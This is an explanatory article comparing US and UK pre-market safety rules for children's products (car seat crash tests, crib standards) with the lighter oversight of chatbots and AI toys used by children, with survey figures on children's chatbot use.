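# Safety Regulation of Children's Products and of AI Products: Car Seats, Cribs and Chatbots Compared

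## What is being compared

Product safety regulation is the law on what a company must do before it sells a product and after the product has hurt someone. In the United States, it has mostly taken its present form since 1970, and it now covers almost everything a child sleeps in, rides in or plays with. Chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, are much newer. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and children began using it and its rivals within a few years. Campaigners and legislators in America and Britain now often argue that some household objects face stricter safety rules before sale than the chatbots children talk to.

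Speakers compare AI with different products. In *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026), published in May 2026, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that rates media and technology for families, argued that the country lets chatbots into children's lives with less attention to safety than it gives their pajamas. In November 2026, two British parliamentarians made other comparisons. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, used the air fryer, and David Davis, a Conservative MP, used medicines. The comparison with medicines was already familiar at Westminster. In a Lords exchange of November 2025, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer likened AI to drugs and wanted some uses to need prior approval and others to be banned. The government side answered that AI services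 are subject to regulation and that existing law already covers many chatbots.

These products reach shops by different legal routes, and Reed's article alone draws on four. Federal law governs the fire resistance of children's pajamas, and a new drug for children needs government approval. For hairdryers, Reed credits Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing organisation that writes its own standards. He also cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' body that crash-tests cars and publishes the scores, though carmakers don't need a score to sell a car.

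Reed's project, the Youth AI Safety Institute set up by Common Sense Media, follows the crash-score model. Its job is to write safety standards for young people's AI, test the products children use most and publish the results. Reed calls this work "evaluation, not regulation" and leaves binding rules to the states and Congress. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the backers, so two makers of widely used chatbots have a stake in the institute that will grade them.

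### Four levels of rule before sale

A pre-market rule is a legal duty that a company must meet before it may sell or release a product. These rules differ most in who decides whether the company has met that duty.

At the lowest level there is only a voluntary standard, a technical specification that experts from industry, consumer groups and government write together and that no law requires makers to follow. Strictly speaking, a product at this level faces no pre-market rule. A voluntary standard can still be useful. UL tightened its hairdryer standard in the early 1990s, and Reed reports that electrocutions then fell from an average of 13 deaths a year to one death in seven years. Shops and insurers can make a private standard hard to ignore. The law also requires a company to notify the federal regulator when its product violates a voluntary standard that the agency relies on.

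Under self-certification, the law sets the standard and the maker declares that its product meets it. No outsider checks the product before it is sold, but the maker is responsible for the declaration afterwards. American car seats are sold this way, although the standard they must meet includes a crash test. British air fryers are also self-certified. The maker has to assess the appliance against legal safety requirements, keep a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity, but doesn't need an outside inspection. Kidron's example is therefore a fairly modest demand, at least in terms of outside checking. It would be even more modest in the United States, where no federal standard deals specifically with air fryers.

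Under third-party testing, an independent laboratory must test a product before the maker may certify and sell it. American cribs and children's pajamas both fall into this category. For pajamas, the federal regulator enforces the flammability standard, a laboratory it recognises tests the garment, and the manufacturer pays the laboratory and signs the certificate. Reed simplifies this arrangement by writing that the regulator tests the pajamas.

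Pre-market approval is the strictest approach. A public authority must examine the evidence and give permission before anyone may sell the product. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) describes the American version for drugs, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires laboratory work, animal tests and human trials to show that a drug is safe and effective. The process takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device, though many simple devices, such as bandages, don't need approval. Davis's comparison with medicines, read literally, is a call for pre-market approval.

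| Product | Level before sale | Who must be satisfied first |
|---|---|---|
| Hairdryer (US, early 1990s) | Voluntary standard | Nobody, as far as the law was concerned |
| Air fryer (UK) | Self-certification | The maker |
| Car seat (US) | Self-certification | The maker |
| Pajamas (US) | Third-party testing | An independent laboratory |
| Crib (US) | Third-party testing | An independent laboratory |
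| Prescription medicine | Pre-market approval | A public authority |

The levels are ordered by how much anyone outside the company checks, not by how hard the test is to pass. A self-certified car seat has to hold a dummy in a simulated crash, and an engineer might well find that more demanding than some of the checks a laboratory runs on a toy. An advocate who calls a product's rules "stricter" may mean that the standard is tougher or that the examiner is more independent, and rules can have one of these features without the other.

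A product's level also depends on the country, so a comparison of chatbots with car seats has to specify which country's car seats it means. In Britain and the European Union, a public authority has to approve a type of car seat before shops may sell it, while American companies certify their own seats.

Some proposals for AI fit none of the four levels. Brookings contrasts medicine with information technology to argue that AI companions are a public health matter, and it describes a ban on access for everyone under eighteen as the most comprehensive measure available. Such a ban would restrict who can use the product, roughly as age limits on alcohol do. A company could still release a new model to adults without testing, certification or permission.

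### Before the sale and after the harm

All four levels apply before a product reaches a home. A second body of law applies once something has gone wrong, mainly through recalls and product liability. In a recall, a company withdraws, repairs or refunds a dangerous product that it has already sold. Under product liability, a maker pays for the injuries that a defective product causes. Most goods are subject to both. Air fryer ovens, for example, can go on sale in America without any official check, but in late 2026 CPSC, the federal product regulator, told owners of certain Kalorik MAXX models to stop using them because of the risk of serious burns.

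A rule that applies before sale can protect the first child who uses a product, but only from hazards that somebody foresaw and wrote into a standard. Recalls and lawsuits can deal with unforeseen hazards, though usually only after people have been hurt.

The Rock 'n Play, an inclined infant sleeper that Fisher-Price introduced in 2009, fell between the two. The National Association of Attorneys General describes the case in *A Review of CPSC and NHTSA Safety Information Transparency and Recall Authority* (2021). No inclined sleepers were on the market when the product appeared, so the regulator had no rule for them and pointed the company to voluntary standards. Fisher-Price recalled the sleeper in April 2019. By then, investigators had linked it to dozens of infant deaths. In 2021, the staff of a congressional committee concluded that the maker of any infant product outside the mandatory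 standards should have to send the regulator evidence of its safety and wait until the regulator found the product safe. That would have moved new kinds of infant product from the bottom level to the top.

The episode bears on the argument about AI because a chatbot is also a new kind of product. Cribs have a strict rule because people had long known how cribs kill. The common complaint that chatbots have no such rule is therefore a less fair test of the American system than how it treats a product that no standard describes. In 2009 it let one such product on to the market and waited. Lawsuits have come early for chatbots as well. Brookings cites the parents who sued Character AI in late 2024 after their son's suicide, which they blamed on its chatbot.

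Three American agencies share most of this work. Congress created the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970, inside the Department of Transportation, to reduce injuries from road crashes. It regulates vehicles and their equipment, including tires and car seats. A 1972 law created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees more than 15,000 types of consumer product, including cribs, toys and household appliances. Both agencies enforce standards, collect complaints, require companies to report defects and arrange recalls. Unlike the FDA with drugs, neither approves products before they are sold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices in most of the economy and enforces the federal law on children's privacy online, so it has authority over many chatbot companies. It does not write safety standards for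 cribs or car seats or run a product testing system.

### The AI products, and how many children use them

"AI" in these arguments covers at least three kinds of product. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, answers questions and helps with tasks for anyone who opens it. A companion chatbot can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Character AI is the best-known example. An AI toy is a physical toy, often a plush animal, that uses a generative AI model to talk to a child.

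General and companion chatbots overlap. Brookings describes companions as having a human-sounding voice, remembering earlier conversations and talking about their own needs and desires, but notes that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI offer companion features too. A child may ask the same chatbot for help with fractions in the afternoon and for comfort at night. The effect of a law that covers only companion chatbots would depend largely on whether its definition includes the second conversation.

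The best recent figures for American children come from Common Sense Media (2026), whose census of media use surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, compared with 55% of 11-year-olds, 73% of 13-year-olds and 77% of teenagers overall. If the sample was spread evenly across the nine years of age, each single-year figure is based on only about 135 children and has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The increase with age is much larger than that.

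Fewer children used a chatbot weekly than had ever tried one. Weekly users made up 47% of teenagers and 26% of children aged 9 to 12. Those who had used AI on the day before the survey had spent about an hour with it. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger users enjoyed it "a lot". The institute suggests that many children treat a chatbot as a tool, like a search engine, though it says teenagers may simply have mixed feelings about it.

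Other surveys give different numbers because they measured different things. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a study by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. Common Sense Media's figure for the same ages was 65%, but it asked about use in free time, and much chatbot use is for schoolwork.

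Estimates vary more for companionship. Reed writes that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers have used AI companions and that more than half do so regularly. Five months earlier, Brookings cited a report in which 15% of teenagers used chatbots for companionship and 18% for advice on personal matters. In the JED survey, nearly two-thirds of students used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That figure includes students who ask a chatbot whether one bad chemistry test will ruin their average. Counting every user of a product with companion features gives a much larger number than asking about companionship itself. The larger number is the better guide to how many children a rule on companion products would affect, while the smaller one is more informative about emotional attachment.

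None of these surveys measures harm. The JED researchers found that students who turned to AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, but could not tell whether the chatbots contributed to these problems or troubled students were more likely to seek them out. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the surveys, told NPR that early data suggest both may be true.

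The figures for AI toys are counts of products, not children. Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that at least 28 such toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing, including a plush rabbit for toddlers that gave sexualised answers. Three weeks later, fifty-two MPs and peers asked the government to take AI toys off sale until they are proven safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). Their request would apply a pre-sale safety check to toys already in shops.

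An AI toy is also the AI product that is legally most like a crib, since its maker plainly intends it for small children. American law requires third-party testing only for products designed or intended primarily for children aged 12 or under. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, so even if the law treated software as a consumer product, their makers could argue that chatbots are not children's products. Yet nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion. In that respect, a general chatbot is closer to Kidron's air fryer, an appliance that companies sell to adults but children in the house also use.

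## Car seats: how a crash test became law

Until the late 1960s, an American car seat was a platform for a small child to sit on, and people did not expect it to help in a crash. *The Child Passenger Safety Movement in the United States* (Tombrello, Stewart and colleagues, 2017), a history by people who campaigned for better seats, dates the modern car seat to 1968, when engineers at General Motors and Ford designed the first crash-tested child restraints. Three years later NHTSA adopted the first federal standard for child seats, Standard 213, which did not include a crash test.

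### The standard of 1971

The 1971 standard tested strength with a static pull, in which a machine applied a steady forward force of 1,000 pounds to a stationary seat. The other main requirements, according to Safe Ride News' *Thirty “Dynamic” Years of FMVSS 213* (2010), were that a harness hold the child in the seat and that the car's own belt hold the seat in the car. The standard did not cover rear-facing infant seats or car beds, although General Motors had developed a rear-facing seat soon after 1968.

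A slow pull of a thousand pounds shows only whether a car seat's straps and frame hold. A seat could survive it and still let a child's head hit the dashboard in a crash. The amount of force is realistic. A 40-pound child slowing down at 25 times the acceleration of gravity (25 g), roughly the peak in a 30 mph crash, loads the harness with about a thousand pounds. But a crash is over in about a tenth of a second, during which the child's head swings forward on a flexible neck and the whole seat may slide, tip or fold on the car's cushion.

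NHTSA defended the rule as a first step, suited to the available technology and the industry's resources. The argument about resources is stronger, because Ford and General Motors had already crash-tested their designs before the standard existed, but few other seat makers had access to a car company's laboratory.

In 1972 *Consumer Reports*, the magazine of a non-profit product-testing group, published crash tests of the car seats then on sale. According to Tombrello and colleagues, almost all the seats were dangerously inadequate, even though they met the federal standard. Stewart (2009), in *More than Forty Years of Progress for Child Passenger Protection*, says "most" were. Stewart also helped edit the longer history by Tombrello and colleagues, so the two accounts are hardly independent, but on either wording a parent who bought a legal seat in 1972 probably took home one that would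 fail in a crash.

Manufacturers reacted sooner than the regulator. During the 1970s several established companies developed seats that passed a 30 mph crash test, using a procedure they had agreed on informally. This was in effect a voluntary standard, and it was tougher than the mandatory federal one. Shops sold these seats alongside others that met only the federal standard. Both kinds were legal, so the federal standard didn't help parents tell them apart. Stewart calls the choice confusing, and adds that very few parents used any restraint.

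Parents' groups campaigned for a stricter rule while NHTSA did its research, and the new version of Standard 213 took effect on 1 January 1981, more than eight years after the magazine's tests. It required a frontal crash test at 30 mph, the speed some makers were already using. Several companies had been passing a crash test for years by then, so it was hard to argue that the industry could not do it. The new version also extended the standard to rear-facing seats and car beds, covered children up to 50 pounds, and set a minimum force for opening the buckle so that a child could not undo it.

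### One seat through the frontal test

The frontal test still has the same basic form. To test a forward-facing seat with a harness, for example, a technician fastens it to a test bench, a standard imitation of a car's back seat mounted on a sled. The technician then straps in a dummy the size of a three-year-old, with instruments in its head and chest. The sled's speed changes by about 30 mph in roughly a tenth of a second. Some laboratories run the sled up to speed and stop it, while others fire it backwards from rest, which loads the dummy in the same way. High-speed cameras record how far the head and knees travel.

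The seat has to keep the dummy within four limits:

| Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Head injury criterion | 1,000 |
| Chest acceleration | 60 g, ignoring peaks that last no more than 3 milliseconds in total |
| Forward travel of the head | 32 inches, or 28 inches with a top tether fastened |
| Forward travel of the knees | 36 inches |

A top tether is a strap that runs from the top of the child seat to an anchor in the car. The seat must stay in one piece. If it has several recline positions, it must stay in the one the technician chose.

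The head injury criterion (HIC) turns the record of the head's acceleration into a single number:

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\;(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the acceleration of the head's centre of gravity in multiples of g, and the times are in seconds. The expression in square brackets is the average acceleration between two moments. The laboratory's software tries every pair of moments up to 36 milliseconds apart and keeps the highest result. The exponent of 2.5 makes a short, violent stop score much worse than a long, gentle one.

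If the head loses the full 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, at a steady rate over 36 milliseconds, it decelerates at 38 g and the score is $0.036 \times 38^{2.5}$, about 320. Halving the stopping time to 18 milliseconds from the same speed doubles the deceleration to 76 g and multiplies the score by 2.8, to about 906, just inside the limit. If the head stops in 12 milliseconds, the deceleration is 114 g and the score is about 1,665, which clearly fails.

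Much of the difficulty of designing a seat comes from conflicts between the limits. An engineer can lower the head and chest readings by letting the dummy travel further before it stops, but a real child who travels too far hits the back of the front seat. The test bench has no front seat, so the 32-inch limit stands in for one. The head injury criterion is also a simplification, because it uses only the straight-line acceleration of the centre of the head. Twisting also injures the brain, and two blows with the same score may twist the head by very different amounts.

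### How makers built to the test

Car seat makers largely dropped the top tether and later restored it as the test changed, although the strap was useful in a crash throughout. Some early seats depended on the tether to work properly, but a survey published in 1983 found that parents often left it unfastened. In 1985 NHTSA began to require that these seats also perform adequately without it. Safe Ride News reports that this practically eliminated tethers from new designs. In September 1999 a tighter limit on head movement took effect, and nearly every maker of forward-facing seats brought the tether back to meet it.

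NHTSA also had to keep expanding the test to cover more children. It extended the standard to belt-positioning boosters in 1994, and in 1996 it required a wider range of dummies, including a newborn and a six-year-old. In 2005 it added a new one-year-old dummy and a heavier version of the six-year-old. Without a dummy of the right size, a laboratory could learn little about how well a seat would protect a child of that size.

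Other hazards came from outside the child seat, and testing with more dummies would not have revealed them. Passenger air bags spread through American cars in the 1990s. They inflate with great force towards the head of a baby in a rear-facing seat, and by August 1996 air bags had killed 21 infants and children, some of them in such seats. The seats could meet Standard 213 because the test bench had no air bag. A task force of the Society of Automotive Engineers had warned of the danger in 1991. In 1996 NHTSA amended Standard 213 to require an air bag warning label on the pad of every rear-facing seat.

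Real cars also differed from the test bench in their seat belts. In 1994 a three-year-old, Dana Hutchinson, died in her safety seat because the car's front belt could not hold the seat properly without an extra buckle. A panel that NHTSA convened the next year recommended a common set of anchors, now called LATCH, so that child seats would no longer depend on belts designed for adults. All new passenger vehicles had the lower anchors by the 2003 model year.

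In a crash test, a technician installs the seat correctly. An NHTSA survey in 1985 found that 65% of users did not, and inspection clinics in Virginia and California in 1989 found errors in around nine seats out of ten. The clinics may have attracted parents who already suspected a problem, so their figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. Stewart cites an NHTSA study in which partial misuse cut a seat's effectiveness by 44%. A seat can therefore pass every test and still protect poorly in a family's car, and anyone who tries to test a chatbot will face a similar gap between laboratory and ordinary use. The remedies for car seats were simpler attachments, a federal rating for ease of use and thousands of people trained to check installations, all of them outside the crash test.

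### Who checks the maker's word

American makers certify their own car seats, but federal law forbids them to certify a seat if reasonable care would give them reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading, as School Transportation News' *NHTSA seeks fix to child safety restraint standard affecting school buses* explains. In practice, a careful company tests its designs on its own crash-test sled or a hired one and keeps the results in case NHTSA asks for them.

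NHTSA then buys seats on the open market and has laboratories test them. In one case, the agency tested the webbing that ties a Baby Trend booster to the car's lower anchors (NHTSA, 2023). Three samples broke at between 13,926 and 14,087 newtons, 6 or 7% below the required minimum of 15,000. The problem may have affected about 101,361 seats, all made within six months. A cheap laboratory test on a few straps revealed the weakness after before-sale paperwork had failed to keep the seats off the market.

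A more recent case shows how long the process can take. In repeated crash tests of the Evenflo All4One, with the dummy facing backwards, the seat reclined and no top tether, the recline mechanism shifted position. NHTSA notified Evenflo, and the company investigated. According to the recall report, Evenflo concluded in January 2025 that the seat did not comply but that the failure was "inconsequential to safety". Manufacturers may petition NHTSA to excuse a failure on that ground, and Evenflo did so in February. NHTSA denied the petition in December in *Evenflo Company, Inc., Denial of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2025). A week later, Evenflo reported a recall that potentially covers 74,710 seats, according to NHTSA's *Recline Position May Shift/FMVSS 213* (2026).

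The seats in Evenflo's petition dated from December 2021 to June 2023, according to PRIA's *Evenflo's Car Seat Safety Plea Shot Down by NHTSA*, a commercial summary of the decision. A baby who rode home from hospital in one of the first seats was about four when the recall began and had probably faced forwards for a year or more, so the check came too late for that child.

An independent laboratory might not have caught the fault before sale. An all-in-one seat can be tested in many combinations of direction, recline, attachment and dummy, and this one failed in a particular combination. A laboratory that had tested the seat upright, or with the tether fastened, might well have passed it. But an outside laboratory would have provided a second opinion from someone who did not stand to lose money over the result.

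### Twenty-five years of the side-impact rule

For more than forty years after 1981, Standard 213 tested car seats only in frontal crashes. The front of a car crumples and gives everyone inside some distance to slow down, but a side door is thin and close to the occupant. In a side impact, the door moves inwards and strikes the occupant or the child seat almost at once. Jahn, in *New car seat standards aim to improve child safety*, a local news report, cites an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate that side impacts cause 28% of all traffic deaths.

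In 2000, Congress told NHTSA to improve the child seat standard and to consider tests for other kinds of crash, including side impacts. After considering them, the agency updated the frontal test and its dummies but did not add a side-impact test. In 2012, Congress directed NHTSA to begin a rulemaking to protect children in side crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213a; Child Restraint Systems* (2025) reports that the agency proposed a test in 2014, issued the final rule in June 2022 and gave makers until 30 June 2025 to comply.

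NHTSA has also been late with safety rules for products other than child seats. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and that by 2022 it had finished six, all late. Its staff has since fallen from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, so a faster pace seems unlikely.

Consumer Reports' *What the New Child Car Seat Regulations Mean for Parents* (2025) points out that car seat makers advertised side-impact protection for years before the United States had a common standard for it. Some of the protection was real, since many seats sold in America already met European rules that included a side test. But parents comparing seats in a shop could not tell what each company had measured.

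The new standard, 213a, covers seats for children up to 40 pounds. In its test, a sled reproduces the sudden sideways movement of a struck car while an imitation door pushes in towards the child seat. For a three-year-old dummy, the limits are a head injury score of 570, calculated over no more than 15 milliseconds, and 23 millimetres of chest compression. For a one-year-old dummy, the seat must keep the head from touching the door. In the frontal test, nothing moves towards the child, so designers working only to that test have little reason to give a seat strong, deep sides.

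The deadline then slipped. In November 2024 a group of companies that included Baby Trend, Diono and Doona asked NHTSA for more time. They warned that there would be fewer seats on sale and that prices would rise, and said that laboratories did not have enough sled time for all the development and certification tests. The companies had an interest in a delay, but their complaint about sled time is still worth taking seriously. Seat makers certify their own products without an outside examiner, but they still need somewhere to run the tests, and every seat maker in the country had the same deadline.

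On 30 May 2025, NHTSA proposed to move the compliance date from 30 June 2025 to 5 December 2026. It invited comments until 30 June, so it had no time to finish the change before the standard became binding. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213a; Child Restraint Systems* (2025), a notice of 2 July under the same title as the proposal, suspended enforcement until the agency published a final rule. Makers that continued to certify seats to 213a still needed a good-faith basis for doing so. Before the suspension, Consumer Reports noted that makers did not have to tell buyers which seats met the standard.

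Press reports have since treated December 2026 as settled. Jalopnik's *Car Seat Manufacturers Face New Testing Regulations To Keep Kids Safer* (2026) describes the delay as done, and Good Morning America tells parents that all seats sold after 5 December 2026 must meet the side-impact standard. The official record is less clear. In November 2025, *FMVSS 213 Updates* (2025), a guide from the CPS Board, which supports the training of car seat technicians, still gave the compliance date as "to be determined". In February 2026, FR Tracker's index for *Docket No. NHTSA-2025-0046* listed only the proposal and the enforcement notice, which it labels a "Final Rule". That label may have misled some readers.

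The difference matters because the suspension ends only when NHTSA publishes a final rule. If the agency has not published one by 5 December 2026, that date alone does not bring the side-impact test into force. Makers would remain where they have been since July 2025, with a standard that exists in law but that the regulator has promised not to enforce.

NHTSA's 2025 proposal would also exempt all restraints sold solely for school buses from the side-impact rule, whatever their construction. The existing rule exempted harnesses, but only those made mainly of flexible material. The company IMMI makes a school bus restraint that combines a soft harness with a rigid base, so its product had to pass a test for a kind of protection it was never meant to give. IMMI had pointed this out in its comments on the 2014 proposal, but the 2022 rule did not fix it.

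### The new frontal test

The date for the updated frontal standard, 213b, is firmer because NHTSA wrote it into a final rule. The same 2012 act had told the agency to modernise the test bench, and NHTSA (2023) issued the updated standard in December 2023. It applies to seats made on or after 5 December 2026, when the old frontal standard expires. Because the regulation applies by date of manufacture rather than sale (eCFR, *Child restraint systems*, 2024), shops may continue to sell seats made earlier.

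The old test bench imitated a 1970s car seat, and the standard itself dates from about the same time, according to Jalopnik. The new bench has the shape and cushioning of a modern back seat, and the laboratory fastens child seats to it with a lap-and-shoulder belt or the lower anchors. Lap-only belts are now rare in back seats, and NHTSA (2024) dropped them from the new frontal tests after the manufacturers' trade association asked it to.

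Under 213b, manufacturers may not recommend forward-facing seats for children who weigh less than 26.5 pounds. The previous minimum was 22 pounds, according to Consumer Reports, which welcomes the change because it keeps children facing backwards for longer while their necks and spines grow stronger. The minimum weight for a booster also rises, from 30 pounds to 40. These are changes more to labels and instructions than to the seats themselves, but they affect which seat parents think a child is ready for.

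Consumer Reports, whose 1972 tests exposed the first standard as inadequate, still runs a tougher crash test than the government's. Its laboratory adds a floor and the back of a front seat to the test bench. The dummy's head can strike the front seat, so engineers can measure the blow instead of inferring the risk from how far the head moves. The floor supports the load leg, a strut on some car seats that steadies them in a frontal crash. The federal bench has no floor, so a company that pays to include a load leg gets no credit for it in the test that the law requires.

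## Cribs: how voluntary standards became mandatory

The first federal crib rule was issued in 1973, two years after the first federal car seat standard, and like that standard it addressed only some of the dangers. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's announcement, *CPSC Sets Crib Safety Standards*, an estimated 150 to 200 infants a year were dying in accidents related to the design or construction of cribs. The rule, which took effect on 1 February 1974, closely controlled a crib's measurements but did little to ensure that the crib would hold together after years of use.

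### The rules of 1973 and 1976

If a crib's slats are too far apart, a baby's body can slip between them until the head catches. The rule therefore allowed no more than 2⅜ inches between slats. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2011), a late reprint of the rule, describes the test. A tester tries to pass a block of that width through the gap, then pulls a wedge between two slats with 20 pounds of force. The gap must not widen beyond 2½ inches.

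The crib's interior had to measure 28 by 52⅜ inches, give or take ⅝ of an inch, and a printed warning gave the minimum safe mattress size, 27¼ by 51⅝ inches. Even in the widest legal crib, a mattress of that size leaves a side-to-side gap of only 1⅜ inches, too small for a baby to slip into. The top of the raised side had to be at least 26 inches above the mattress support.

Many cribs had a drop side, a front side that slid down so that an adult could reach the baby easily. The rule required that releasing its latch take either at least 10 pounds of force or two separate actions, so that a child could not easily do it. The rule also banned wood screws from joints that the owner would take apart. It prohibited, in general terms, hardware that could injure a child, but it required no wear test on the hardware. Instead, it required the assembly instructions to tell owners to keep the bolts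 tight.

The 1976 rule set similar limits for portable and odd-sized cribs but exempted those with mesh sides. In 1982 CPSC added a test for cutouts, decorative openings in the end panels that could catch a child's neck. Under all these rules, makers themselves declared that their cribs complied and kept their test records for three years in case CPSC asked to see them.

### How ASTM writes a standard

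Most of what the federal rules did not cover was left to voluntary standards. ASTM International, a private standards body, issued its first standard for full-size cribs in 1988, according to CPSC's final crib rule, published in the Federal Register in December 2010. Underwriters Laboratories also wrote a crib standard, but manufacturers did not follow it.

An ASTM committee brings together manufacturers, testing laboratories, consumer advocates, academics and government staff. For children's products, CPSC staff supply reports of deaths and injuries with names removed. Task groups work out requirements to address the hazards, and members vote on the text.

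Employees of the product's manufacturers may hold up to half the seats on the standards committee. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, points out that this limit does not cover consultants and laboratories, though they may depend on the same manufacturers for business. CPSC staff can now vote on final standards but cannot block them, and the standards committee does not have to consult a doctor, even about a product for infants.

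Manufacturers' involvement helps because they know how their products are built and which changes are practical. But a voluntary standard can take the place of a binding one. Between January 1985 and September 1996, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) learned of 138 incidents in which crib slats may have come loose, 12 of them fatal. In a 1996 staff paper, the CPSC concluded that neither its own rules nor the voluntary standard adequately addressed the problem.

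CPSC began work on a federal rule that December, and its staff then helped ASTM add a slat requirement to the voluntary standard. The federal rulemaking stayed open until 2010. Meanwhile, the ASTM standard did not specify how many sides of the crib a laboratory had to test, so a manufacturer could test just one.

### Danny Keysar

Kolcraft made the Travel-Lite portable crib under the Playskool brand. On 12 May 1998, 16-month-old Danny Keysar was in one at a licensed child care home in Chicago when its top rails folded into a V and strangled him. Users had to turn hinges to hold the rails of this type of crib in place, according to a CPSC warning in Justia's *Kolcraft, Evenflo, Century, Draco & Baby Trend Cribs & Play Yards Recalled*. The rails on newer models locked automatically.

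The Travel-Lite had been off the market for years. According to the University of Chicago's *The Playskool Travel-Lite Crib* (2021), it went on sale in December 1989, Kolcraft stopped shipping it in April 1992, and the recall followed in February 1993, after three deaths. A fourth child died in July 1995. A case study from the Online Ethics Center reports that CPSC closed its file in June 1996 without knowing what had happened to 76% of the 11,600 cribs sold. Kids In Danger's *Danny's Story* recounts that Danny was the fifth child to die and that a sixth died three months later in New Jersey.

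State inspectors had approved the child care home eight days before Danny's death. His parents, Linda Ginzel and Boaz Keysar, learned of the recall the day before his funeral, according to the journalist E. Marla Felcher, a family friend. The recall had made the crib's danger public, but the people using the crib had not heard about it.

The Travel-Lite probably never had to pass a federal strength test either. The Consumer Federation of America's *Section 104 of the CPSIA* describes it as a mesh portable crib or play yard, a type that the 1976 rule exempted. Even for rigid portable cribs, no federal test checked whether the rails stayed up.

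Danny's parents founded Kids In Danger, an advocacy group, and campaigned first in their home state of Illinois. The Christian Science Monitor's *Turning grief into a grass-roots movement* reports that California and several other states already had crib laws, passed after the death of another child, Danny Lineweaver. In 1999 Illinois adopted a broader law that banned the sale of recalled children's products and required inspectors to look for them in licensed day care centres.

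In 2004 Ginzel told Congress that people had asked her why the crib's original owner had not sent in a registration card, which would have let the company contact the owner. The Travel-Lite had not come with a card. Congress passed the CPSIA four years later, after recalls of millions of cribs and of millions of toys containing too much lead. Section 104 of the act is named after Danny.

### What section 104 requires

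Section 104 turns voluntary standards into federal law one type of product at a time. It applies to durable products for children under five, such as cribs, high chairs and strollers. For each type, CPSC must consult consumer groups, manufacturers and independent experts on how well the existing voluntary standard works. It must then issue a mandatory standard that is "substantially the same" as the voluntary one, or stricter if CPSC decides that would further reduce the risk of injury.

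The voluntary standard thus becomes a mandatory minimum, and CPSC can start from tests that engineers have already developed. Congress also required independent laboratories to test these products before sale and manufacturers to include the registration cards Ginzel had asked for.

CPSC has to revisit its standards periodically, and it still draws on ASTM's work. The testing company Intertek (2026) reported that in May 2026 CPSC adopted the 2025 edition of ASTM's standard for full-size cribs, which has stronger requirements for mesh and fabric sides. The change took effect on 1 August, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Tighten Rules on Baby Cribs to Prevent Tiny Tragedies* (2026).

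This approach depends heavily on the quality of the voluntary standard. CPSC may tighten a weak standard, but its staff must first recognise the weakness and support a stricter requirement with evidence, which was plentiful for cribs.

### Why cribs were still killing children

Between November 2007 and April 2010, CPSC received reports of 3,584 crib incidents through its Early Warning System, a pilot project that followed up many reports with investigations. Of these, 3,520 involved full-size cribs or cribs of unknown size, and they included 147 deaths. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standards for Full-Size Baby Cribs and Non-Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2010), the proposal for the new rule, breaks them down:

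| Cause of death | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Soft bedding | 62 |
| Baby lying face down | 17 |
| Window blind, electrical or other cords | 12 |
| Other causes unrelated to the crib's structure | 16 |
| Drop-side failure | 18 |
| Other structural failure or assembly problem | 17 |
| Circumstances unknown | 5 |

The reports are an incomplete count of crib deaths, and few concern incidents before 2007. Still, 107 of the 147 deaths did not involve a structural failure or design flaw. A stronger crib might have prevented the 35 structural deaths, about a quarter of the total, but it would not have kept a baby from suffocating in a quilt. CPSC concluded that no performance test for cribs could address extra bedding and relied on educating parents instead.

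In nearly all the deaths from structural problems, part of the crib broke or came loose, and the child became trapped in the gap this opened. With a drop side, failed hardware could let one edge of the side pull away while the rest stayed attached.

The old federal rules did little to keep defective cribs off the market. CPSC had announced 46 recalls of more than 11 million cribs since 2007, and all but seven were for defects that did not violate those rules. A crib could meet the requirements for slat spacing and mattress support size and still come apart.

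In 2009, ASTM revised its voluntary crib standard to limit movable sides, which effectively ended the traditional drop side. Its 2010 edition added further tests, and in December 2010 CPSC made the new ASTM standards mandatory with a few changes.

### A crib's life in the laboratory

The 2010 rule requires a crib's sides to stay fixed, with no movable section less than 20 inches above the mattress support. It still allows a gate whose top section folds down, so that a shorter parent does not have to reach over a full-height side.

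The rule's main tests imitate what children do to cribs:

- **Shaking:** a machine pushes and pulls on the middle of each top rail with 27 pounds of force, 9,000 times vertically and then 9,000 times horizontally.
- **Jumping:** a 45-pound weight drops repeatedly, every four seconds, onto a test mattress.
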